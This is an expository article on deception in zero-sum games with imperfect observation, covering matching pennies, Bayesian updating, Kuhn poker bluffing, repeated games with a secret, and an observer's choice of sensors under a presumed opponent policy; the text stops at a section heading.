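# Deception by unexpected moves in zero-sum games with imperfect observation

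## Zero-sum games, beliefs and what counts as deception

A zero-sum game is a contest between two players in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Examples include penalty kicks, two-player poker and an intruder's attempt to get past a guard. Often one player cannot see everything that happens and fills the gaps by predicting what the opponent will do. An opponent who knows the prediction can profit by making a move it rules out. Game theorists and researchers in automated planning study this as a form of deception. The deceiver acts so that the other player forms or keeps a false belief, and gains from it. The observer holds that belief and sees only part of the game.

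*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) gives examples from sport and computer security. In the first, a player makes a fake run to draw the opponents' attention while a team-mate, whom the opponents presume to be standing still, runs the other way, outside their field of vision. In the second, an intruder leaks data through a slow, primitive channel that the defenders don't watch because they assume no intruder would use anything so inefficient.

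### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows the basic tools. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses a penny to Odd if they differ. A payoff matrix lists Even's gain for every pair of moves, and Odd's gain is the same number with the sign reversed.

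| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

An Even who always plays heads loses every round once Odd notices. The remedy is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among the moves at random with set probabilities. If Even plays heads with probability $p$ and Odd plays heads with probability $q$, Even's expected payoff is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p(1-q) - (1-p)q = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

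Take $p = 0.7$. Odd's best answer is to play tails every time ($q = 0$), and Even then loses 0.4 of a penny per round on average. In general an Odd who knows $p$ can hold Even to $-|2p-1|$, and the best Even can do about that is to set $p = 1/2$, which makes the loss zero. Zero is therefore Even's security value, the expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The same sum done from the other side gives Odd a guarantee of zero too. When both play half and half, neither gains by departing alone, and a set of policies with that property is an equilibrium. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation.)

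Orpa and Li (2020), in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, give the general definition of the guarantee for a player who wants a large payoff $\gamma$ as $\max_\sigma \min_\tau \gamma(\sigma,\tau)$. The player picks the policy $\sigma$ with the best worst case over all the opponent's policies $\tau$. The opponent's guarantee is $\min_\tau \max_\sigma \gamma(\sigma,\tau)$. If the two guarantees are equal, the game has a value.

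*Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) calls equilibrium play "safe" even if the opponent discovers the policy. In matching pennies, the expression above is zero for every $q$ when $p = 1/2$, so Even wins nothing on average, even against an Odd who always plays heads. To do better, Even has to predict Odd's move and play it with probability above $1/2$, but Odd can exploit that bias.

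### Hidden states, noisy sensors and Bayes' rule

Now suppose Even is a guard and Odd is an attacker who approaches by the left or right road. The payoffs are the same as before, so the guard gains 1 by standing on the attacker's road and loses 1 otherwise. But the guard also has a sensor that reports the correct road 80% of the time.

The attacker's road is part of the state of the game. Hespanha and colleagues define the state as all the information needed to describe how the game will evolve, once the players' decision rules are known. Chess and Go put the whole state on the board, while poker and bridge hide some of it in the other players' hands. A player who cannot see the state can still hold a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revise the belief with Bayes' rule when an observation comes in. If $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$ and $O(s,\omega)$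 is the chance of observing $\omega$ in that state, the new probability is

$$b'(s) = \frac{O(s,\omega)\,b(s)}{\sum_{q} O(q,\omega)\,b(q)}.$$

Suppose the guard presumes that attackers take the left road nine times in ten, and the sensor reports "right". The probability that the attacker really is on the right road becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31.$$

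So the guard still thinks left is more than twice as likely as right, and goes left. This reasoning is correct if the nine-in-ten figure is accurate. In that case, always going left earns the guard 0.8 per round on average, while following the sensor earns only 0.6. But if the attacker always goes right, a guard who reasons this way loses every round, even though the sensor is usually correct.

A cautious guard would follow the sensor, which wins four times in five whichever road the attacker picks and so guarantees an expected payoff of 0.6. An attacker who picks a road by tossing a fair coin can prevent the guard from expecting more, so 0.6 is the security value of the game with the sensor. The trusting guard gave up that guarantee for a chance at 0.8.

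### Games that go on

Most contests last for more than one move. The usual model for them is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each stage the game is in some state, both players choose a move at the same time, a payoff changes hands, and chance selects the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and on both moves. Karabag and colleagues write such a game as a list $(S, A^1, A^2, P, r, s_0, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two players' moves, $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $r$ is the payoff to player 1 (player 2 receives $-r$), and $s_0$ is the starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later payoffs: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a payoff ten stages away counts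 for about 35% of an immediate one. Player 1 tries to maximise, and player 2 to minimise, the expected discounted total

$$V^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are their policies.

Shapley showed that each state can be treated as a small matrix game, like matching pennies, if every entry in the matrix includes the discounted value of the next state. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example in which the row player picks top or bottom and the column player picks left or right. Top-right and bottom-left earn the row player 1 at every stage from then on, and bottom-right earns 0 at every stage from then on. Top-left earns nothing at the current stage, but the players choose again at the next one. If only one stage counted, the row player would mix evenly and could guarantee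 half of the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.75$ the guarantee rises to two thirds, and the row player picks top two thirds of the time, because the chance to choose again after top-left has positive value.

In Shapley's model both players learn the state before every move, so nobody can have a false belief about it. A model that leaves room for one is the one-sided game in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019). One player sees everything except the move the opponent is making at that moment, and the other has only a belief. Over many stages that belief needs two kinds of update. Sensor readings correct it, by the rule above. Between readings the player has to push it forward, by asking where the opponent has probably gone:

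$$b_{\text{next}}(s') = \sum_{s} b'(s) \sum_{m} P(s,a^1,m,s')\,\pi^2(s,m).$$

Here $a^1$ is the player's own move, $m$ runs over the moves open to the opponent, and $\pi^2$ is the opponent's policy. Orpa and Li point out that such a belief depends on the opponent's strategy, and that attackers and defenders do not share their strategies with each other. The observer therefore has to assume a policy for the opponent, called the presumed policy. If it is wrong, the formula still returns probabilities that add up to one, so the calculation does not reveal the mistake.

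Theorists often avoid the difficulty by treating the belief as the state. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) describes this standard reduction, which turns a game with a hidden state into a fully observable game played on beliefs, with the same value over any fixed number of stages. But in that game both players know the belief. An observer with the wrong $\pi^2$ has a private belief, and a deceiver who can work out what it is knows something about the game that the observer does not. In Orpa and Li's approach, a player instead tracks a list of payoffs, one for each state the opponent might be in, and can compute it without knowing the opponent's strategy. A player can therefore play safely without a presumed policy, at least in games like those they study, where both sides see each other's moves.

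### Two ways to gain

Hespanha and colleagues distinguish two ways a move can bring future rewards. It can take the game to a state that favours the player, as when a chess player wins a rook or an attacker gets closer to an unguarded gate. It can also make the opponent believe the game is in a different state from the real one, and so act to the player's advantage. They call the second kind a deception move, and it is possible only when the opponent has partial information. They study it in a game where a defender shows some units and camouflages others.

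Partial information also changes how players reason. A chess player sees the whole board and has to think only about future moves. A player who cannot see the whole board, they note, often has to form hypotheses about the opponent's past moves as well, which is how the player can come to hold a false belief.

A single move can both improve the attacker's position and mislead the guard. The attacker who slips down the right road is in a better position than the guard thinks. The position is better because the guard is mistaken, and it would be worth much less if the guard knew about it.

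### Competing definitions of deception

Deception is a broad idea in ordinary usage. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) starts from the philosopher James Mahon's definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or never acquire a true one. This definition is hard to apply when beliefs are probabilities. A guard who thinks there is a 69% chance that the attacker is on the left road does not exactly hold a false belief, even if the attacker is on the right. Deciding whether the guard has been deceived requires a standard to compare the belief against, and theorists have chosen different ones.

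Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. Suppose the true state is $\theta$. A message $m$ is deceptive if some other available message $n$ leaves the truth possible in the receiver's mind, and the belief after $m$ is a blend of the belief after $n$ with a belief that gives $\theta$ no probability at all:

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad \rho(\theta) = 0,\quad 0 \le p < 1.$$

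Put simply, $m$ leaves the receiver further from the truth than $n$ would have. Actions count as messages if the receiver can see them.

Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. He defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, regardless of how anyone interprets it. If a seller makes an inflated claim and every buyer discounts it, the seller has lied but deceived nobody. A true statement can also deceive by leaving out something important. Suppose that in matching pennies, Odd announces "I will play heads" before each round. In equilibrium, Even ignores the announcement and Odd plays tails half the time. Odd therefore often lies but never deceives Even, because Even's belief does not depend on what Odd says.

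Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) define deception differently in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They treat play as non-deceptive if it follows a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy, and as deceptive if no such strategy could replace it. They measure deception by the deception bonus, which is the payoff from the best sequence of moves minus what the best announced mixed strategy would have earned over the same number of rounds. Randomising counts as unpredictability, not deception, so in their model a player who follows a minimax-optimal mixed strategy (one that guarantees the security value) deceives nobody.

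The two definitions part company over a simple signalling game adapted from Sobel. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the sender sees it. In state 1 the sender always sends B. In state 0 the sender tosses a fair coin and sends A or B. A receiver who knows this policy and sees A is certain of state 0. After B, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. Now let the state be 0 and the coin pick B. The receiver gives the truth a probability of one third, when A would have made it a certainty, so by Sobel's definition the sender has deceived. Yet the sender could print the policy in a newspaper and nothing would change, since the receiver knew it already. By the standard of Ahmadi and colleagues there is no deception. (Their games have no private information, so applying the test here means letting the sender publish a rule for each state.)

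The disagreement covers much ordinary play. Sobel holds that mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive when the receiver sees the action of a better-informed sender, as in poker bluffing. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) takes a similar view, using "purposeful deception" for belief manipulation that arises in equilibrium because it improves the deceiver's payoff. Sobel cites Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani for the opposing view that deception requires false beliefs, which cannot occur in equilibrium.

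The two usages describe real but different sources of profit. In the signalling game, the receiver is sometimes wrong but right on average, and the value of the game already includes whatever the sender gains. The guard at the fork is wrong on average, and the attacker profits from that error: an attacker who announces a policy at best loses 0.6 per round, whereas one who goes right without announcing it wins 1 against the trusting guard. Announcing the plan would eliminate the gain, so this is deception by the test of Ahmadi and colleagues. It also fits Mahon's phrase about keeping a false belief. Sobel's definition fits less well, because the attacker's move changes the state as well as signalling it, and if the guard has no sensor, the move does not affect the guard's belief.

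The more confident the guard is, the more evidence it takes to change the guard's mind. If the guard initially gives the left road a 90% probability, two "right" readings in a row are enough. At 99%, it takes four. If the guard is certain, no number of readings is enough, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood by the right road's prior probability, which is zero. The observer's presumption need not be foolish. In the games of Karabag and colleagues, the observer presumes that the deceiver is playing an equilibrium policy, and the deceiver gains by departing from it. Deception by unexpected moves is a departure of this kind, and it works because the observer assigned the move little or no probability.

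## Bluffing and concealment against an opponent whose beliefs are correct

Good poker players expect their opponents to mislead them. A player can know exactly how often a rival bets on a worthless hand and still be unable to tell whether the current bet is a bluff. Game theory's classic results on deception concern opponents like this, who know the other side's policy and update their beliefs correctly.

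### Kuhn poker

The standard example dates from 1950, when Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut the game down to a pack of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in an ante of one unit and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. Player I then either passes or bets one more unit. A hand can go five ways:

| Player I | Player II | Player I again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
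| passes | passes | | higher card wins 1 |
| passes | bets | folds | player II wins 1 |
| passes | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | player I wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with the 1 or fold the 3. Player I gains nothing by opening with a bet on the 2, because an opponent with the 1 would fold and an opponent with the 3 would call. Player II may as well pass with the 2 after a pass, for much the same reason. Five probabilities remain:

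- Player I bets the 1 with probability $\alpha$, bets the 3 with probability $\gamma$, and calls with the 2 (after passing) with probability $\beta$.
- Player II bets the 1 after a pass with probability $\xi$, and calls with the 2 with probability $\eta$.

Betting the 1 is a bluff. Passing with the 3 conceals a strong hand, and Kuhn calls this underbidding. He found that player II has a single optimal policy, $\xi = \eta = 1/3$. Player I has a family of optimal policies, in which $\gamma$ can be anything from 0 to 1, provided that $\alpha = \gamma/3$ and $\beta = \gamma/3 + 1/3$. In each of these policies, player I bets the 1 a third as often as the 3.

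To see why the ratio is one to three, suppose player II holds the 2 and player I bets. Before the bet, player I was equally likely to have the 1 or the 3. Bayes' rule now gives

$$P(1 \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma} = \frac{\gamma/3}{\gamma/3+\gamma} = \frac14.$$

Folding costs player II the ante, a payoff of −1. Calling wins 2 units a quarter of the time and loses 2 units the rest of the time:

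$$\tfrac14 (2) + \tfrac34 (-2) = -1.$$

Calling and folding are worth the same to player II, so knowing player I's policy does not help player II choose between them. If player I bluffed more often, player II would do better to call every time, and if less often, to fold every time. Player II's bluffs follow the same ratio. After a pass, player II bets every 3 and a third of the 1s, so calling and folding are also worth the same to a player I who holds the 2.

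Player II's calls likewise make player I indifferent between passing and betting with the 1. Passing loses the ante of 1. If player I bets, half the time player II has the 3 and player I loses 2. Otherwise player II has the 2 and folds with probability $\tfrac23$, so player I averages $\tfrac23(1) + \tfrac13(-2) = 0$. Betting is therefore also worth −1.

Similar sums give player I an average of $-1/3$ with the 2 and $7/6$ with the 3. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the value of the game to player I is

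$$\tfrac13(-1) + \tfrac13\left(-\tfrac13\right) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac76\right) = -\tfrac1{18}.$$

Kuhn thinks it plausible that the disadvantage comes from having to move first.

Against player II's optimal policy, then, player I's bluffs earn nothing at all. They matter because of what player II could do if they stopped. Suppose player I bets every 3, never bets the 1, and player II knows it. Player II folds the 2 whenever player I bets, so player I's best card wins only the ante, and the expected loss doubles to 1/9 per hand. Bluffing with every 1 is worse. Player II then calls with every 2, and player I loses 5/18 per hand. (Both figures assume that player I plays the 2 as well as possible.)

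Player I can play optimally without ever bluffing. In the optimal policy with $\gamma = 0$, player I opens with a pass whatever the card, so the pass carries no information about it. Every optimal policy for player II requires bluffing with a 1 exactly a third of the time.

The one-to-three ratio depends on the stakes. If the ante is $a$ and the bet is $b$, the indifference calculation gives a ratio of $b$ to $2a+b$, so the share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet. But in Kuhn's solution for other stakes, bluffing can also disappear as the bet grows. When the bet is smaller than the ante, player I bets every 3 and bluffs at the ratio above. When it is between one and two antes, player I never opens with a bet and only player II bluffs. At two antes or more, neither player needs to bluff, and the game is worth zero.

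The cut-off at two antes comes from player II's bluff with the 1. If player I has the 2 and folds, the bluff turns a loss of $a$ into a gain of $a$. If player I has the 3 and calls, the bluff costs player II an extra $b$. The two cases are equally likely, so even if player I always folds the 2, the bluff is profitable only if $b < 2a$.

### Two reasons to bluff

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing in poker. The first is to look strong with a weak hand, so that the opponent folds a better one. The second is to look weak with a strong hand, so that the opponent pays to see it. A player who never bluffs cannot do the second, because opponents soon learn to fold to that player's bets. A bluff meant to look strong succeeds when the opponent folds, but a bluff meant to make the opponent doubt later bets works best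 when the opponent calls and sees the bad cards.

Bluffing and concealment have both been described as inverted signalling. Bridge partners signal when they use their bids to inform each other about their cards. A poker player's bets also carry information, but to an opponent, so the player has a reason to make it misleading.

Both motives appear in Kuhn's game. When player I bets with the 1, he sometimes wins the ante because player II folds the 2. With the 3, player I earns 7/6 on average, but would earn only 1 if player II always folded the 2 to a bet. Player II sometimes calls with the 2 only because some of the bets are bluffs.

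Mathematical models of bluffing predate Kuhn's. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace them to a 1938 book by Émile Borel and to section 19 of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. In von Neumann's version, each hand is a random number between 0 and 1. The first player checks or bets. The higher number wins the antes after a check, while the second player can call or fold after a bet. In the solution for an ante of 1 and a bet of 1, the first player bets every hand above 0.7 or below 0.1, and the second player calls with any hand above 0.4. The bluffs are a tenth of all hands and the strong bets are three tenths, again a ratio of one to three. Here the first player wins an average of a tenth of a unit per hand.

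Neither player randomizes in this solution. The second player knows exactly which hands the first player bets, and is uncertain only because the first player's hand is hidden. But Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes instead of one. Norman gives a modified solution for that case, in which the first player bluffs at random with low hands.

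### Misled in one hand, right on average

A player can know how often an opponent bluffs and still fold a winning hand. Sobel argues that a receiver with accurate beliefs about the sender's policy is not deceived on average, but that a particular message can still lead the receiver to a worse decision. The receiver knows this will happen but can prevent it only by ignoring the messages altogether.

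In Kuhn poker at $\gamma = 1$, player I always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 a third of the time. When player II holds the 2, they initially assign probability 1/2 to player I holding the 1. A pass raises that probability to 1, and a bet lowers it to 1/4. If player I bets with the 1, player II's belief moves away from the truth, and player II folds the better card two thirds of the time.

Over many such hands the errors balance. When player II holds the 2, player I bets two thirds of the time and passes one third of the time, so the average belief is

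$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac13\cdot 1 = \tfrac12,$$

which is where it started. Of every four bets player II sees with the 2, one on average comes from the 1, exactly as Bayes' rule predicts.

Sobel would call this bet a bluff. He reserves the word for a deceptive action that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the truth, and Player I would certainly pass the 1 against an opponent who could see it. His definition covers the random bluffs in Kuhn's game but, oddly, excludes the deterministic ones in von Neumann's model, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to explain bluffing. In that model a low hand always bets, so a check would make the second player rule out a low hand. The bet leaves the second player closer to the truth than a check would, so it is not deceptive by Sobel's definition.

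The argument also applies outside card games. Sobel describes a model by Kristóf Madarász in which a sender reports whether a state is high or low, earns a reward for reporting "high", and incurs a larger penalty if an audit exposes a false report. In equilibrium, as in the earlier signalling game, the sender reports a high state truthfully and sometimes lies about a low one. The receiver audits when the cost of auditing is low and otherwise acts on an estimate that correctly accounts for the lies.

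Ignoring the messages is a poor remedy for bluffing. Calling every bet with the 2 ensures that player II never folds a winning hand to a bluff. But player I can respond by never bluffing and always betting with the 3, and then gains 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18.

### Keeping a secret over many rounds

A player who must keep the same secret for many rounds has a harder problem than a poker bluffer, who gets a new card every hand, because any use of the secret may give it away. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes their model. At the start, chance selects one of two payoff matrices, $G^a$ with probability $p$ or $G^b$ otherwise, and only player 1 learns which. The players then play that matrix repeatedly. Both see all the moves, but player 2 does not see the payoffs. Player 1 wants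 a high long-run average payoff, and player 2 wants it low.

Player 1 could decide to ignore the secret and play the same way in both states. That amounts to playing the average matrix $pG^a + (1-p)G^b$. Its value is $u(p)$:

$$u(p) = \max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x(i)\,y(j)\left[\,p\,G^a(i,j) + (1-p)\,G^b(i,j)\right],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies.

**Hiding everything.** Let the matrices be

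$$G^a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. In state $a$ only the top-left cell has a nonzero payoff, and in state $b$ only the bottom-right cell does. If player 1 ignores the state and plays top with probability $1-p$, the expected payoff is $p(1-p)$ against either column. Player 1 can do no better without using the secret, so $u(p) = p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 per round at even odds.

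In the long run, player 1 does best to toss a fair coin every round and never use the secret. If the two states are equally likely, playing top in state $a$ and bottom in state $b$ earns 1/2 in the first round, twice what ignoring the secret earns. But the first move shows player 2 the state, and from then on player 2 can choose the column that gives player 1 nothing. The total stays at 1/2 however long the game lasts, whereas ignoring the secret earns as much after two rounds and more from the third round on.

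**Revealing everything.** If both matrices are negated, player 1 has to avoid top-left in state $a$ and bottom-right in state $b$. Ignoring the state gives player 1 $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, a loss of 1/4 per round at even odds. But player 1 can use the state to get zero every round, by playing bottom in state $a$ and top in state $b$, since those rows contain only zeros. Player 2 learns the state from the first move but can't use it to reduce player 1's payoff, so player 1 has no reason to hide it.

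Aumann and Maschler proved that in both cases, and in everything between them, the long-run value of the game is $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$, the smallest concave function that lies on or above $u$. (A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph.) In the example where hiding is best, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is already concave, so $\operatorname{cav} u = u$. With the minus signs, $u$ is zero at its endpoints and negative between them, so $\operatorname{cav} u$ is zero everywhere.

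Player 1 reaches $\operatorname{cav} u$ by controlling how much to reveal. Player 1 can move player 2's belief from $p$ to one of several new beliefs $p_s$, with probabilities $\lambda_s$, whenever the new beliefs average out to the old one, $\sum_s \lambda_s p_s = p$. To do this, player 1 sends signal $s$ with probability $\lambda_s p_s/p$ in state $a$ and $\lambda_s(1-p_s)/(1-p)$ in state $b$. The signal can be a move. After sending it, player 1 reveals nothing more and earns $u(p_s)$ per round, so the average over signals is $\sum_s \lambda_s u(p_s)$. The highest such average is $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$.

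Tomala (2021) argues in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* that player 1 gains nothing by announcing signals. If player 1 sent a message before play began and player 2 could not read it, player 2 would have fewer policies to choose from than if it were readable, so player 1 would do at least as well. But such a message is only a private coin toss, which player 1 could make anyway. The game without messages is therefore worth at least as much to player 1 as the game with them.

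**Revealing part.** In Renault's third example partial disclosure beats both extremes:

$$G^a = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the two states are equally likely, player 1 earns nothing in the long run by revealing the state, because player 2 then picks the middle column in state $a$ and the left column in state $b$. Hiding the state also earns nothing, because player 2 can pick the right column, which is all zeros in the average matrix. Player 1 does best by choosing a row at random at the start and playing it forever, with top chosen with probability 3/4 in state $a$ and 1/4 in state $b$. Seeing top raises player 2's belief in state $a$ to 3/4, and at that belief top earns player 1 at least 1 per round on average, whichever column player 2 chooses.

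Suppose player 2 answers top with the middle column. Player 1 then gets 0 in state $a$ and 4 in state $b$, so all of player 1's profit comes from the quarter of cases in which player 2's belief favours the wrong state. Player 2's belief is correct on average and player 2 knows the policy, but switching columns would not help. Player 2 also loses 1 on average with the right column, and loses 3 with the left.

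### Why player 1 cannot do better

Player 2's correct beliefs limit how much player 1 can use the secret. If player 2 knows player 1's policy, player 2's current belief equals the expected value of the next one. The expected squared changes in the belief then sum to at most $p(1-p)$, however long the game lasts. At even odds, this bound is 1/4. In a long game, the belief must therefore barely change in most rounds. In those rounds, player 1 barely uses the secret and earns about $u$ at the current belief.

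Renault's proof also bounds player 1's average payoff in a game of $T$ rounds. In the example where hiding is best, at even odds, this payoff is at most $1/4 + 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.35 per round over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000. Player 1's average advantage from being informed never grows as the game gets longer.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$ without these beliefs, and so without knowing player 1's policy. Player 2 only needs to track a payoff for each possible state, as in Orpa and Li's approach. The method goes back to David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once. In the same example, player 2 tracks how often top-left and bottom-right have come up. These frequencies are player 1's average payoffs if the state is $a$ and $b$, respectively. If only the first average is above 1/4, player 2 plays right. If only the second is above 1/4, player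 2 plays left. If both are, player 2 mixes the columns, with more weight on the one that stops the larger excess. Over the long run neither average stays above 1/4, so player 1 cannot earn more than that in either state. Player 2 never forms a belief about the state, so player 1 has no belief to falsify.

This protection can fail when the long-run average is replaced with another payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allow any payoff that stays the same when finitely many rounds are changed. The informed player can still guarantee $\operatorname{cav} u$, but in one of their examples the game has no value, so the uninformed player cannot hold the payoff down to that level. The game can also lack a value when both players have private information. Renault reports an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which the most player 1 can guarantee is −1/4 per round,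 while the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to is 0.

### When the opponent has the policy wrong

Player II in Kuhn poker can secure an average gain of 1/18 per hand whatever player I does. Bluffs make player II fold some winning cards, but the 1/18 already accounts for those losses. No pattern of bluffing can push the average result of a player who follows the equilibrium policy below the security value. *Feints*, by Hendricks and McAfee, also studies misdirection as equilibrium behaviour, in a model where the defender sees signals of the attacker's plans.

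An unexpected move can do more damage, because the opponent is wrong about the policy itself. Suppose player II presumes that player I bets every 3 and never bluffs. Player II's best response is then to fold the 2 to every bet. But player I instead bets every 1 and passes every 3. If player II still bluffs with a third of the 1s, player I's payoff with the 1 rises from its equilibrium value of −1 to −1/2, and the payoffs with the other two cards don't change. Player I's expected payoff goes from a loss of 1/18 per hand to a gain of 1/9.

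How well this reversed policy does depends entirely on player II (the figures assume that player I calls with a third of the 2s):

| Player II | Player I's average payoff per hand |
|---|---|
| presumes that player I never bluffs, and folds every 2 to a bet | +1/9 |
| follows Kuhn's optimal policy | −1/18 |
| knows the reversed policy and plays the best response | −7/18 |

Against the optimal policy, the reversal does not lower player I's expected payoff, because betting and passing are equally good with either the 1 or the 3. But an opponent who learns of the reversal can exploit it. Kuhn's own policies don't carry this risk, because player I can announce any of them and still lose only 1/18 per hand on average.

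A false presumption can do as much harm in a repeated game, even though player 2 sees every move. In the earlier example where hiding is best, at even odds, player 2 might presume that player 1 tosses a fair coin every round, as the optimal policy requires. Under that policy top is equally likely in both states, so by Bayes' rule player 2's belief stays at one half however many times in a row player 1 plays top. Both columns then look equally good to player 2, who tosses a coin between them. Player 1 can then play top every round in state $a$ and bottom every round in state $b$, and earn 1/2 per round, double the value of the game.

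Player 2's calculation assumes a fair coin, even though a fair coin would almost never land the same way a thousand times in a row. A player who instead estimated the policy from past rounds would soon notice the discrepancy, though an opponent can exploit some learners too. The player who keeps the two running averages needs no estimate and still limits player 1 to 1/4 per round in the long run.

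## How a prediction about the opponent becomes a blind spot

An observer who sees only part of the game has to decide what to watch as well as what to do, and a prediction about the opponent influences both decisions. Karabag and colleagues model such an observer in a stochastic game. The observer is player 1, who wants a large payoff, and the deceiver is player 2. The observer has several sensors but cannot use them all at once.

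### One time step

At each stage the observer does five things in order:

1. Start from a belief $b_t$ about the current state.
2. Choose a set $I_t$ of sensors whose total cost fits a budget $C$.
3. Take the readings and update the belief to $b'_t$ by Bayes' rule.
4. Choose a move.
5. Predict the next state, which gives the belief $b_{t+1}$ for the next stage.

The model treats the sensors' errors as independent, so the observer multiplies their likelihoods together. If $\omega^i$ is the reading of sensor $i$ and $O^i(s,\omega^i)$ is the chance of that reading in state $s$, the update in step 3 is

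$$b'_t(s) = \frac{b_t(s)\prod_{i\in I_t} O^i(s,\omega^i)}{\sum_q b_t(q)\prod_{i\in I_t} O^i(q,\omega^i)}.$$

Unlike this update, the prediction in step 5 uses the presumed policy, through the same formula as before. The result is the starting belief for the next stage, so the presumed policy affects which sensors the observer switches on next and how far their readings can shift the belief.

The observer chooses a move using $Q^*(s,d)$, the expected discounted total from playing $d$ in state $s$ if both players follow their equilibrium policies afterwards. $d$ can be a single move or a random mixture. The observer considers every mixture that the equilibrium policy uses in some state, and picks the one with the highest average $\sum_s b'_t(s)\,Q^*(s,d)$. This rule adapts $Q_{\text{MDP}}$, a shortcut from single-player planning. The shortcut is optimistic because it treats the state as visible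 from the next stage on, so the observer never makes a move just to gain information.

### Choosing what to watch

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$, it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 1/2$ and zero when the answer is certain. An earlier sensor rule, by Ghasemi and Topcu, minimises the entropy of the state as a whole and so gives no extra weight to uncertainty that could lead to an expensive mistake. Karabag and colleagues instead take each state in turn, measure the uncertainty about whether the game is in it, and weight that by the stakes:

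$$\sum_s H(\mathbb{1}_s \mid \text{readings})\,\Delta(s), \qquad \Delta(s) = \max_d Q^*(s,d) - \min_d Q^*(s,d).$$

$H(\mathbb{1}_s \mid \text{readings})$ is the average of $h$ over the readings the observer expects to get. The weight $\Delta(s)$ is how much better the best choice is than the worst in state $s$. If the observer's choice makes no difference there, $\Delta(s) = 0$ and uncertainty about that state has zero weight.

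Suppose a guard thinks an attacker is equally likely to be at any of four doors, two into a vault and two into a shed. Picking the right door saves 9 at the vault and 1 at the shed. The guard has one camera, which can cover either the vault doors or the shed doors. Both placements are equally good by plain entropy, since each leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. The weighted measure of the remaining uncertainty is 1 if the camera covers the vault and 9 if it covers the shed, so the guard watches the vault.

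Finding the best set of sensors is a hard combinatorial problem, so the observer builds the set greedily, adding at each turn the sensor that lowers the weighted sum most, until the budget runs out. An extra sensor never raises the sum, but the greedy set is provably close to the best one only under a further assumption about how the sensors' readings relate to each state.

The starting belief matters as much as the stakes when choosing a sensor. In an extended version of the fork example, the attacker also chooses an early or a late hour, and the guard wins 1 for matching both the road and the hour, and 0 otherwise. The guard again believes the attacker will go left with 90% probability, and expects the hour to be chosen by a fair coin. The guard can afford one perfect sensor, which can show either the road or the hour. All four states have the same stakes, $\Delta = 1$. The road sensor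 would leave a weighted sum of 2, because the hour would remain a coin toss, while the hour sensor would leave $2h(0.1) \approx 0.94$. The guard therefore buys the hour sensor and, if the belief about the road is right, wins 90% of the time, compared with 50% with the road sensor.

### Why ignoring things can be rational

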